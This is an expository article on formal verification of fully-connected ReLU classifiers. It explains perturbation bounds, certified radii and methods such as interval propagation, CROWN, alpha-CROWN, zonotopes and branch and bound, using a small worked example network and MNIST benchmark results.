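# Formal verification of fully-connected classifiers and the limits of certified perturbation bounds

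## What a perturbation bound says about a classifier

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. One widely studied property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if no change to that input within a certain limit, called the perturbation bound, alters its classification. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, might show that a network still classifies a particular image of a seven as a seven as long as no pixel changes by more than 2% of the range from black to white.

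Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies even though they differ very slightly from an ordinary input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after constructing an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Biggio and colleagues had independently evaded support vector machines and neural networks in much the same way, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with guarantees.

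One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked was a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each. It misclassified only 1.64% of its test images, but perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with black and white one unit apart) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of them. Testing a network with random noise is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the worst small perturbation.

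### A fully-connected ReLU classifier

A fully-connected network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. In most verification work that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) confirmed in a large comparison that most verifiers support only ReLU.

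The last layer has one unit per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are the class scores, or logits, and the network assigns the input to the class with the highest score. For a network with $L$ layers, weight matrices $W^{(k)}$ and bias vectors $b^{(k)}$, the whole computation is

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\big) \ \text{ for } k < L, \qquad f(x) = W^{(L)} h^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}.$$

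Training chooses the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards and treats them as fixed.

The standard dataset for such experiments is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fully-connected networks on MNIST became the common test case for two reasons. The images need very little preparation, as LeCun, Cortes and Burges note in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, and a network can classify them accurately while staying small enough for an exact proof. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues reached 97% accuracy with 24 units in each hidden layer, when exact methods could handle a few hundred units at most. Later researchers had a reason to reuse the same networks, since results on a shared network are easier to compare. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron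 Relaxation* (2026) continues the practice, reporting on 344 robustness questions about fully-connected MNIST networks.

A typical example comes from *PEREGRiNN* (2020), a paper on a verifier of that name. The network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and ten class scores, which makes about 269,000 weights and biases. Nobody can follow a proof about it by hand. The following network, with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, is small enough for that:

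$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$
$$A = 1.5 + h_1, \qquad B = h_2.$$

At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so class A scores 2.5 and class B scores 1. If A is the correct class, the network classifies this input correctly with a margin of 1.5.

### Norms, margins and local robustness

Calling a perturbation small requires choosing a way to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the input of the small network moves from (1, 0) to (1.3, −0.4), the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5.

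The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm but 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm, while turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both. A bound in one norm must therefore be converted before it can be compared with a bound in the other. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the ℓ2 norm, and their average of 0.058 per pixel corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. Most later work on verification uses ℓ∞, and distances from here on are in ℓ∞ unless stated otherwise.

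The norm ball around an input $x$ is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of $x$. For the ℓ∞ norm, this ball is a box, because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes the box with one pair of linear inequalities per pixel, −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε, and also requires every perturbed pixel to stay within the valid range from 0 to 1. The box appeals to people who write verifiers largely because it is so simple to describe, but it does not necessarily contain the changes that matter in practice.

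The margin of a classifier at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Writing $y$ for the correct class,

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

and the classification is correct while $m(x)$ is positive. The small network has the margin $1.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Local robustness at $x$ for a given ε is then the statement that the smallest margin over the norm ball is positive:

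$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m(x') > 0.$$

Brau and colleagues use a weaker definition, calling a classifier robust at an input if its prediction stays the same throughout the ball, whether or not that prediction is right. They warn that for a misclassified input, such a proof only guarantees that the network stays wrong throughout the ball. When the margin is taken from the correct class, as above, a misclassified input has a negative margin even before any perturbation, so it cannot count as robust at any ε.

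### Three distances for one input

For a given network, the critical radius of a correctly classified input is the distance from it to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. Computing this radius requires an exact solver, a program that analyzes the network without approximating it, and for many networks this takes too long. Researchers often have only a lower and an upper bound on the radius instead.

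The lower number comes from a verifier. If a verifier proves local robustness for some ε, the critical radius cannot be smaller than ε, and ε is a certified radius. The higher number comes from an attacker, meaning a person or program that looks for misclassified inputs close to the original. The distance to the nearest one found so far is the attack distance, and the critical radius cannot be larger than that. So

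certified radius ≤ critical radius ≤ attack distance.

Accepting the first inequality requires trusting that the verifier made no mistake, but anyone can check the second by running the network on the input that the attacker found.

The difference between the attack distance and the certified radius is the verification gap. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues illustrate it with an input whose critical radius is 0.0035. They tested values of ε at fixed steps of 0.002. The verifier proves robustness at ε = 0.003 and finds a misclassification at 0.005, so the gap is 0.002, the smallest their steps allow. The gap is larger when the verifier runs out of time or memory on the values in between. This happened 61 times over 2,301 network-image pairs, all on fairly small MNIST networks with standard training.

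A small certified radius can mean that the network is fragile at that input, or that the network is robust there but the verifier is too crude to prove it. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provable robustness are logically independent: a network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier, whose exact distance has a simple formula, may have tiny distances everywhere. The distance at which an attack succeeds helps to distinguish the two explanations. If it is just above the certified radius, no verifier could certify a much larger one.

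A failed attack, on the other hand, does not prove that no adversarial input exists. In the small network, with $x_2$ fixed at 0, both hidden units always have the same value, so the margin stays at 1.5 however far $x_1$ moves. An attacker who varies only $x_1$ will therefore never find an error. Varying $x_2$ soon leads to the input (1, −1), at a distance of 1, where the hidden units are 0 and 2, A scores 1.5, B scores 2, and the network gives the wrong answer.

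Real attacks are much better than this because they follow the gradient, the direction in which a small step changes the scores fastest, but they can still miss the nearest misclassified input. Carlini and colleagues measured the gap on a small network with 24 units in each hidden layer, using a complete solver called Reluplex to look for the nearest input that the network would assign to a chosen wrong digit. Reluplex finished 38 of 90 such searches in the ℓ∞ norm. On those 38, a strong gradient-based attack had found misclassifications at an average distance of 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. These averages are close, but the 52 unfinished searches may well have been the harder ones. In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the best distance that an iterative attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

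The same weakness has misled people who design defences. Carlini and colleagues recall that new attacks soon broke seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers had correctly reported that known attacks failed, but this left the critical radius unknown.

### The three answers of a verifier

Given a network, an input and a value of ε, a verifier can return one of three answers. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes them as 1 for a proof of local robustness, −1 for a counterexample (a misclassified input inside the norm ball), and 0 for an inconclusive result ("unknown").

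Verification can be inconclusive because many verifiers compute only a lower bound on the smallest margin over the ball. If the bound is positive, the correct class stays ahead everywhere in the ball and the proof is finished. If the bound is negative, the smallest margin may be negative or positive, so the verifier has to return "unknown" unless it also finds a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations, where a network passes although a misclassification exists, and completeness as ruling out false alarms, where a robust network fails to pass. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

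Incomplete verifiers are typically sound, as König and colleagues note, so their proofs are as valid as those of complete verifiers. However, they produce fewer proofs, which Tjeng and colleagues attribute to the use of a relaxation, an easier problem whose solutions include all those of the original. A proof for the easier problem also holds for the network, but some robust inputs remain undecided. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided, but more time will settle more of them.

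In the best case, a verifier decides every image. For one MNIST classifier and ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found a misclassification for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that are correctly classified and proved robust. For this classifier it was 95.62% at ε = 0.1, and no better verifier could raise it. When a verifier returns "unknown" for some images, those images count against certified accuracy even though many of them may be robust.

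VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, penalises unsound answers heavily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply its counterexample, which the organisers then run through the network. A proof of robustness cannot be checked this quickly, because it is a claim about every point in the ball.

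For the small network at (1, 0), the input (1, −1) is a counterexample for ε = 1, so the critical radius is at most 1. The margin of 1.5 is a difference between scores, so it does not determine how far the input can move before B's score exceeds A's. To find that distance, a verifier has to work out how far A's score can fall and B's can rise while $x_1$ and $x_2$ each stay within ε of their starting values.

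## Bounding the output by propagating sets through the layers

The fastest verifiers bound the network's output over the whole norm ball at once. They start from the box of allowed inputs and compute a simple shape that contains every value the first layer can produce from it. They repeat this for each later layer, starting from the previous layer's shape. The shape around the output gives a lower bound on the margin, which the proof requires.

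The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving facts about computer programs by running them on descriptions of sets instead of single values. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) traces its first use on neural networks to AI², a framework by Gehr and colleagues. The exact set of possible outputs is usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier uses a larger, simpler set, which is called a relaxation. The larger set includes every possible output, but it may also include some that no allowed input produces, which can make the bound too low.

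### Interval bound propagation

The simplest shape is a box, which consists of one lower and one upper bound for each unit. Interval bound propagation computes these boxes layer by layer. In a linear layer, an output is lowest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight sits at its upper bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write this compactly using the midpoint and half-width of each interval. If the inputs of the layer lie between $l$ and $u$, then

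$$\mu = \frac{u + l}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{u - l}{2}, \qquad l' = W\mu + b - |W|\,r, \qquad u' = W\mu + b + |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the verifier only has to apply it to the two ends: $\max(l', 0)$ and $\max(u', 0)$. The calculation needs two matrix multiplications per layer, which makes it about as expensive as classifying two inputs.

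In the small network at (1, 0), $x_1$ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and $x_2$ between −ε and ε. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ therefore lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. As long as ε is at most 0.5, neither can be negative and the ReLUs change nothing. A's score is then at least 1.5 + (1 − 2ε) and B's is at most 1 + 2ε, so

$$m \ge 1.5 - 4\varepsilon.$$

This is positive for every ε below 0.375, which is the radius that intervals certify.

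The bound is pessimistic because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The unit $h_1$ reaches its minimum of 1 − 2ε only at the input (1 − ε, −ε), and $h_2$ reaches its maximum of 1 + 2ε only at (1 + ε, −ε). Both extremes require the lowest $x_2$, but the first requires the lowest $x_1$ and the second the highest. The intervals do not capture the fact that the two hidden units share their inputs. In the doctoral thesis *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, Durand (2025) calls this the dependency problem and gives its simplest case: if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

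Geometrically, this loss is what Durand calls the wrapping effect. The first layer of the small network turns the square of allowed inputs into a diamond standing on one corner. Interval propagation encloses the diamond in an upright box with twice its area, and the next layer takes that box as its input. Suppose a network took sums and differences twice in a row, with every unit active. The two layers together would compute $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, each with a range of width 4ε, but intervals would give a width of 8ε. After four such layers, the intervals would be four times too wide. This growth with depth is the main reason intervals do badly on ordinary networks, and Gowal and colleagues themselves describe the bound as often loose unless the network has been trained to suit it.

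Bounding the two output scores separately can loosen the bound on the margin unnecessarily. Suppose both scores in the small network had an extra $h_1$ added to them, so that $A = 1.5 + 2h_1$ and $B = h_1 + h_2$. The margin would not change at any input, but bounding the scores separately would give 1.5 − 8ε and halve the radius to 0.1875. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the subtraction, so that the verifier bounds the difference of the scores directly. The extra $h_1$ then cancels before any interval arithmetic, and the bound returns to 1.5 − 4ε. This method cannot remove the error in the hidden layers, because the ReLUs prevent those layers from being merged in the same way.

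### Linear bound propagation

A verifier can keep track of shared inputs by storing formulas instead of numbers. Linear bound propagation bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the input, so the effects of a coordinate that pushes two units in the same direction can cancel out. Two closely related versions are CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues' *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues' *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019).

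The obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear. Suppose the verifier already knows that the input $z$ of a ReLU unit lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is at least 0, the unit is always active and its output is simply $z$. If $u$ is at most 0, the output is always 0. Neither case needs any approximation. The unit is unstable if $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, and the verifier then encloses the output $h$ between two straight lines:

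$$\alpha z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at $z = l$ to $u$ at $z = u$, and is the lowest straight line that stays on or above the graph between them. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. CROWN sets α to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

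With these lines in place, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each hidden unit by one of its two lines. A unit with a positive coefficient gets its lower line and a unit with a negative coefficient gets its upper line, so the result can only be smaller than the true margin.
3. It replaces each $z$ by the weighted sum that defines it, which leaves a linear function of the layer before.
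4. It repeats the second and third steps until only the inputs remain.

The final expression has the form $a \cdot x + c$. Its minimum over the norm ball around $x_0$ is $a \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$, because the worst perturbation moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient.

The lines require $l$ and $u$ for every unit, which the verifier computes with the same procedure, treating each hidden unit in turn as the output. DeepPoly stores the results as two numbers and two linear expressions per unit, a format that *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes in detail. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same substitution rule as above, which replaces each unit with its lower or upper expression depending on the sign of its weight.

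For the small network, the margin is $1.5 + h_1 - h_2$. While ε is at most 0.5, both units are active and the substitution is exact:

$$1.5 + (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 1.5 + 2x_2 \ge 1.5 - 2\varepsilon.$$

The $x_1$ terms have cancelled, which could not happen with intervals. At ε = 0.375, the linear bound gives a margin of 0.75, while intervals give 0.

For larger ε both units are unstable, with $l = 1 - 2\varepsilon$ and $u = 1 + 2\varepsilon$. Take ε = 0.6, which puts the input of each ReLU between −0.2 and 2.2. The unit $h_1$ has a positive coefficient in the margin, so it gets its lower line. CROWN's rule selects slope 1, giving $h_1 \ge x_1 + x_2$. The unit $h_2$ gets its upper line, $h_2 \le 0.917\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2)$. Substituting both leaves approximately

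$$m \ge 1.317 + 0.083\,x_1 + 1.917\,x_2,$$

which is lowest at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = -0.6$, where it equals 0.2. The network is therefore robust at ε = 0.6. The same calculation for a general ε above 0.5 gives $m \ge 2 - 3\varepsilon$, so the certified radius is 0.667.

In a large network there is no such formula for the radius, because $l$, $u$ and the lines all change with ε. Zhang and colleagues use a binary search instead. They compute the bound for some ε, try a larger value if the bound is positive and a smaller one otherwise, and stop when the steps become small enough.

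For ε = 2/3, CROWN's bound reaches zero at the input (1/3, −2/3). The true hidden values there are $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the true margin is 0.5. CROWN's lower line puts $h_1$ at −1/3, although a ReLU's output cannot be negative, and its upper line puts $h_2$ at 7/6. Together these errors lower the margin from 0.5 to zero.

Giving the lower line a slope of 0, the other extreme, would be worse. The bound would drop from 0.5 to −0.5 as soon as ε passed 0.5, and the certified radius would stay at 0.5. The choice of slope can therefore matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on larger networks by comparing CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, the average radius rose 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997, and the average time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a seven-layer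 network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the average radius rose 26%. These radii cover only one randomly chosen wrong class per image, so they are upper limits on what the same method would certify against all nine wrong classes.

Linear bounds also work for activation functions other than the ReLU. CROWN encloses smooth functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent between straight lines, with about 20% more computation.

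### Optimised slopes

CROWN's rule sets the slope for each ReLU separately, without accounting for the unit's effect on the margin. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the slopes that give the largest final bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) developed this method, now known as α-CROWN.

In the small network, only the slope α of the lower line for $h_1$ matters. Write $s = (1 + 2\varepsilon)/(4\varepsilon)$ for the slope of the upper line for $h_2$. After substitution, $x_1$ has the coefficient α − s. For ε above 0.5, the lower bound on the margin is

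$$0.5 + \alpha - 2\varepsilon \ \text{ if } \alpha \le s, \qquad 1 - \varepsilon - (2\varepsilon - 1)\,\alpha \ \text{ if } \alpha \ge s.$$

It rises with α until α reaches s and falls afterwards. At the peak the coefficient of $x_1$ is zero, so $x_1$ cancels just as it did when both units were active. The bound there is

$$m \ge 1 + \frac{1}{4\varepsilon} - 2\varepsilon,$$

and it stays positive up to ε = 0.683. At ε = 0.68, for example, slope 1 gives a bound of −0.04 and proves nothing, while the optimised slope of 0.868 gives 0.008 and completes the proof.

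A network with hundreds of unstable units has hundreds of slopes to choose, and they interact. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. It starts with those given by a quick rule such as CROWN's, calculates how a small change in each slope would affect the final bound, moves all the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any that have left the range from 0 to 1. The search may miss the best slopes, but the bound is sound wherever it stops.

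An older alternative is linear programming, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. A linear program can use both lower lines at once, requiring $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$. Together with the upper line, these constraints enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains it. For fixed $l$ and $u$, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program, a result that Xu and colleagues take from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The linear program for the small network therefore also gives 0.683.

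In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses fixed values of $l$ and $u$. The slopes in the early layers affect $l$ and $u$ in the later ones, so improving the slopes also narrows the later triangles. A linear program cannot improve $l$ and $u$ in this way, because treating them as variables would make the constraints non-linear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot over 200 steps, the α-CROWN bound starts far below the linear program's bound and soon overtakes it. Solving a second linear program with the improved $l$ and $u$ then tightens the bound only slightly. Xu and colleagues put α-CROWN's speed advantage at one or two orders of magnitude, because its calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which run quickly on a graphics processor (GPU).

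The remaining error in the small network comes from the upper line for $h_2$. At ε = 0.683 the relaxed minimum lies at the input (0.683, −0.683), where the true values are $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1.366$. The network classifies this input correctly, with a margin of 0.134, but the upper line allows $h_2$ to be 1.5. Changing the slope of the lower line for $h_1$ cannot correct this overestimate. Complete verifiers reduce such errors with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases where an unstable unit has a fixed sign.

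### Zonotopes and semidefinite relaxations

Zonotopes keep track of shared inputs as they propagate forwards through the network. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of error terms, each of which can vary between −1 and 1. In the small network, $x_1 = 1 + \varepsilon e_1$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon e_2$, so the inputs of the two ReLUs are $1 + \varepsilon e_1 + \varepsilon e_2$ and $1 + \varepsilon e_1 - \varepsilon e_2$, and $e_1$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new error term to cover the distance between them. Salman and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to using Fast-Lin's equal slopes. Equal slopes happen to be optimal in the small network, so zonotopes certify 0.683 there, which is better than CROWN. On the larger networks, however, CROWN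 gained 21% and 26% over equal slopes. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, a zonotope verifier called DeepZ reached a verified accuracy of 97% at ε = 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average.

Semidefinite relaxations also keep information about pairs of units. They start from the fact that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ holds exactly when $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h(h - z) = 0$. The verifier replaces every product of two quantities with a new variable, collects these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products must be. Because the matrix includes products such as $h_1 h_2$, the relaxation can exclude combinations of values that look possible when each ReLU is enclosed separately. Salman and colleagues' framework relaxes each non-linear layer separately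 and does not cover this approach, which they do not see how to extend to operations such as max-pooling. Durand reproduces a comparison by Batten and colleagues in which the basic semidefinite relaxation is looser than the triangle for a stable unit, where the triangle is exact. This led researchers to add linear constraints to the semidefinite relaxation. The matrix is also large. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, it has 1,297 rows and columns and about 1.7 million entries, and the solver has to keep the whole matrix positive semidefinite while it minimises the margin.

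### Lipschitz bounds

A different approach is to bound how fast the margin can change, without describing the set of possible outputs. If a perturbation of size ε can never change the margin by more than $K\varepsilon$, an input with margin $m$ keeps its classification for every ε below

$$\frac{m}{K}.$$

The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, and any larger number also gives a valid but smaller radius. Brau and colleagues state the result for the individual scores instead of the margin. If no score can change faster than some rate in the ℓ∞ norm, the margin is divided by twice that rate, since the correct score may fall while another rises.

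The easiest way to find a valid $K$ is to multiply one number per layer. For the ℓ∞ norm, this number is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the weight matrix, which limits how much the layer can enlarge the largest change among its inputs. The ReLU contributes a factor of 1 because it never enlarges a change. In the first layer of the small network, the absolute weights of each hidden unit add up to 2, as do those of the margin $1.5 + h_1 - h_2$. The product is 4, so the certified radius is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375.

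Intervals gave the same radius for the same reason. The margin reaches its factor of 2 only if $h_1$ falls by 2ε while $h_2$ rises by 2ε, and no single input perturbation does both. While both units are active, the margin is $1.5 + 2x_2$ and changes at a rate of 2, half the rate the product allows.

In general the product is looser still. Each factor describes the worst direction for one layer, but the first layer usually cannot change its output in the direction that is worst for the second. Each factor is the largest row sum in its layer and applies to every unit, even those with small weights. The product also does not depend on the input, so it treats a unit that is switched off throughout the norm ball as if it passed on every change in full. Interval propagation avoids the last two sources of looseness, so its radius is never smaller than the product's.

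The bound also depends on the norm used to compute it. In the ℓ2 norm, the number for a layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most it can stretch a straight-line distance. For the small network, this is √2 for the first layer and √2 for the margin, so the product is 2 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.75. A square that extends 0.53 in each direction from (1, 0) fits inside a disc of that radius, so the ℓ2 calculation also certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.53, which is larger than the direct calculation gives. This conversion helps only in low dimensions. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are 28 times as far from the center as its faces, so the conversion divides the radius by 28.

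A verifier can tighten the constant by bounding the rate of change only within the norm ball, as Fast-Lip, a companion method to Fast-Lin, does. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Fast-Lip certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00264 on the four-layer MNIST network, about a quarter of CROWN's 0.00997. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network it certified 0.00008, compared with CROWN's 0.00169. It was no faster than Fast-Lin on either network, so there was little reason to prefer it for an existing network.

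The plain product has the advantage of holding for every input, so the verifier computes it once and can then get a radius from the margin after a single forward pass, with no binary search. For that reason, Brau and colleagues recommend it for networks whose designers control the layer norms from the start. They expect the product to be large and the certificates to be small on a network trained without such control.

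### Cost and current use

The computational complexities below are for $L$ layers of $n$ units each and one value of ε, and they omit constant factors. The radii are for the small network at (1, 0).

| Method | Cost | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of ℓ∞ layer norms | $Ln^2$ | 0.375 |
| Interval bound propagation | $Ln^2$ | 0.375 |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | $L^2n^3$ | 0.667 |
| Zonotopes | up to $L^2n^3$ | 0.683 |
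| Optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | $L^2n^3$ per gradient step | 0.683 |

Bounding the hidden units raises the computation from $Ln^2$ to $L^2n^3$. To obtain $l$ and $u$ for all $n$ units of one layer, CROWN multiplies weight matrices, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for each earlier layer, and it repeats this for every layer. Zonotopes require a similar amount of computation because each unstable unit adds an error term that must be propagated through all later layers. For four layers of 1,024 units, $L^2n^3$ is about 4,000 times as large as $Ln^2$. The running time is still polynomial, whereas exact solvers may need exponential time. Better implementations have also reduced the running time in practice. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* mentions a later version of the analysis that ran up to 170 times faster than DeepPoly and handled networks with up to 967,000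 neurons.

Most of these methods are in use today, usually as part of a larger tool. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, optimises the slopes for the hidden layers and the output together on a GPU and adds branch and bound, according to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines zonotopes, optimised slopes and exact solvers. PyRAT, in third place, and CORA, in sixth, rely on zonotopes. NNV, in fifth, uses star sets, which have a centre and directions like zonotopes but allow further linear constraints. Agate uses plain intervals and compensates for their looseness by cutting the input region into smaller pieces. It came last of the 13 tools, partly because of a bug that invalidated its counterexamples. None of the teams mentions semidefinite relaxations or Lipschitz bounds in its description.

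The competition entry SuperSimple shows roughly how far the fast methods get without splitting into cases. Konstantin Kaulen submitted it as a minimal baseline. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It finished ninth, ahead of four tools with more elaborate methods.

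## Finding the exact distance to a misclassification

Linear bounds certify the small network at (1, 0) up to ε = 0.683, and the nearest misclassification found so far is at distance 1, so the critical radius is between the two. A complete verifier can find it by dividing the norm ball into cases that are easier to bound than the whole.

### Splitting on the sign of a unit

A verifier needs to relax a ReLU only while the sign of its input is uncertain. It can therefore split the ball into the part where a unit's input is at least 0 and the part where it is at most 0. The unit is linear on each part, and a separate proof for each part together cover the whole ball.

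In the small network, the remaining error came from the upper line for $h_2$, whose input is $x_1 - x_2$. Splitting on the sign of that input gives two cases:

- If $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Since $h_1$ is never below $x_1 + x_2$, the margin is at least $1.5 + (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 1.5 + 2x_2$, which is at least $1.5 - 2\varepsilon$.
- If $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, then $h_2 = 0$. Since $h_1$ is never negative, the margin is at least 1.5.

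The network is therefore robust for every ε below 0.75. At the input (1, −0.75), both classes score 1.75, so the margin is 0. Lowering $x_2$ any further gives B the higher score, so the critical radius is exactly 0.75. The bounds with optimised slopes certified 91% of this distance, and the interval bounds certified half of it.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. If the lower bound on the margin over the whole ball is not positive, the verifier runs the network on the input with the lowest relaxed margin to check whether it is a real counterexample. If it isn't a counterexample, the verifier chooses an unstable unit, splits on its sign and repeats the procedure on both parts. Once every sign is fixed in some part of the ball, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact smallest margin. The procedure therefore always ends with a proof or a counterexample,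 although $n$ unstable units have up to $2^n$ combinations of signs.

The choice of which unit to split on strongly affects the number of cases. At ε = 0.7, the best linear bound for the small network is −0.043, so the verifier has to split. Splitting on $h_2$ gives bounds of 0.1 and 1.5 and completes the proof. Splitting on $h_1$ instead leaves the bound at −0.043 on both sides. The relaxed minimum lies at (0.7, −0.7), where the input of $h_1$ is 0 and its relaxation is already exact, so fixing the sign of that input doesn't raise the bound. The verifier would then have to split both parts on $h_2$ as well. One of the four resulting cases is empty, because both units can be inactive only if $x_1$ is zero or negative, and $x_1$ is at least 0.3 in this ball.

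Verifiers for networks with few inputs often split the input box instead, halving the range of one coordinate. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges for the hidden units, so many of these units become stable. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and the signs of units on larger ReLU networks, according to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected. Splitting inputs works poorly for images, since halving each of 784 pixel ranges once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

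### The mixed-integer encoding

A general-purpose optimiser can do the splitting if the verifier writes the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable unit with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable $a$ that records whether the unit is active:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

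When $a = 1$, the fourth constraint becomes $h \le z$. Together with $h \ge z$, this gives $h = z$, and $h \ge 0$ rules out negative inputs. When $a = 0$, the third constraint becomes $h \le 0$, so $h = 0$, and $h \ge z$ rules out positive inputs. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU.

The weighted sums and the norm ball are already linear. An optimiser such as Gurobi can then search the ball for an input with a margin of zero or less. It can also directly minimise the distance to a misclassified input. For the small network, this second formulation gives a distance of 0.75 without a search over ε.

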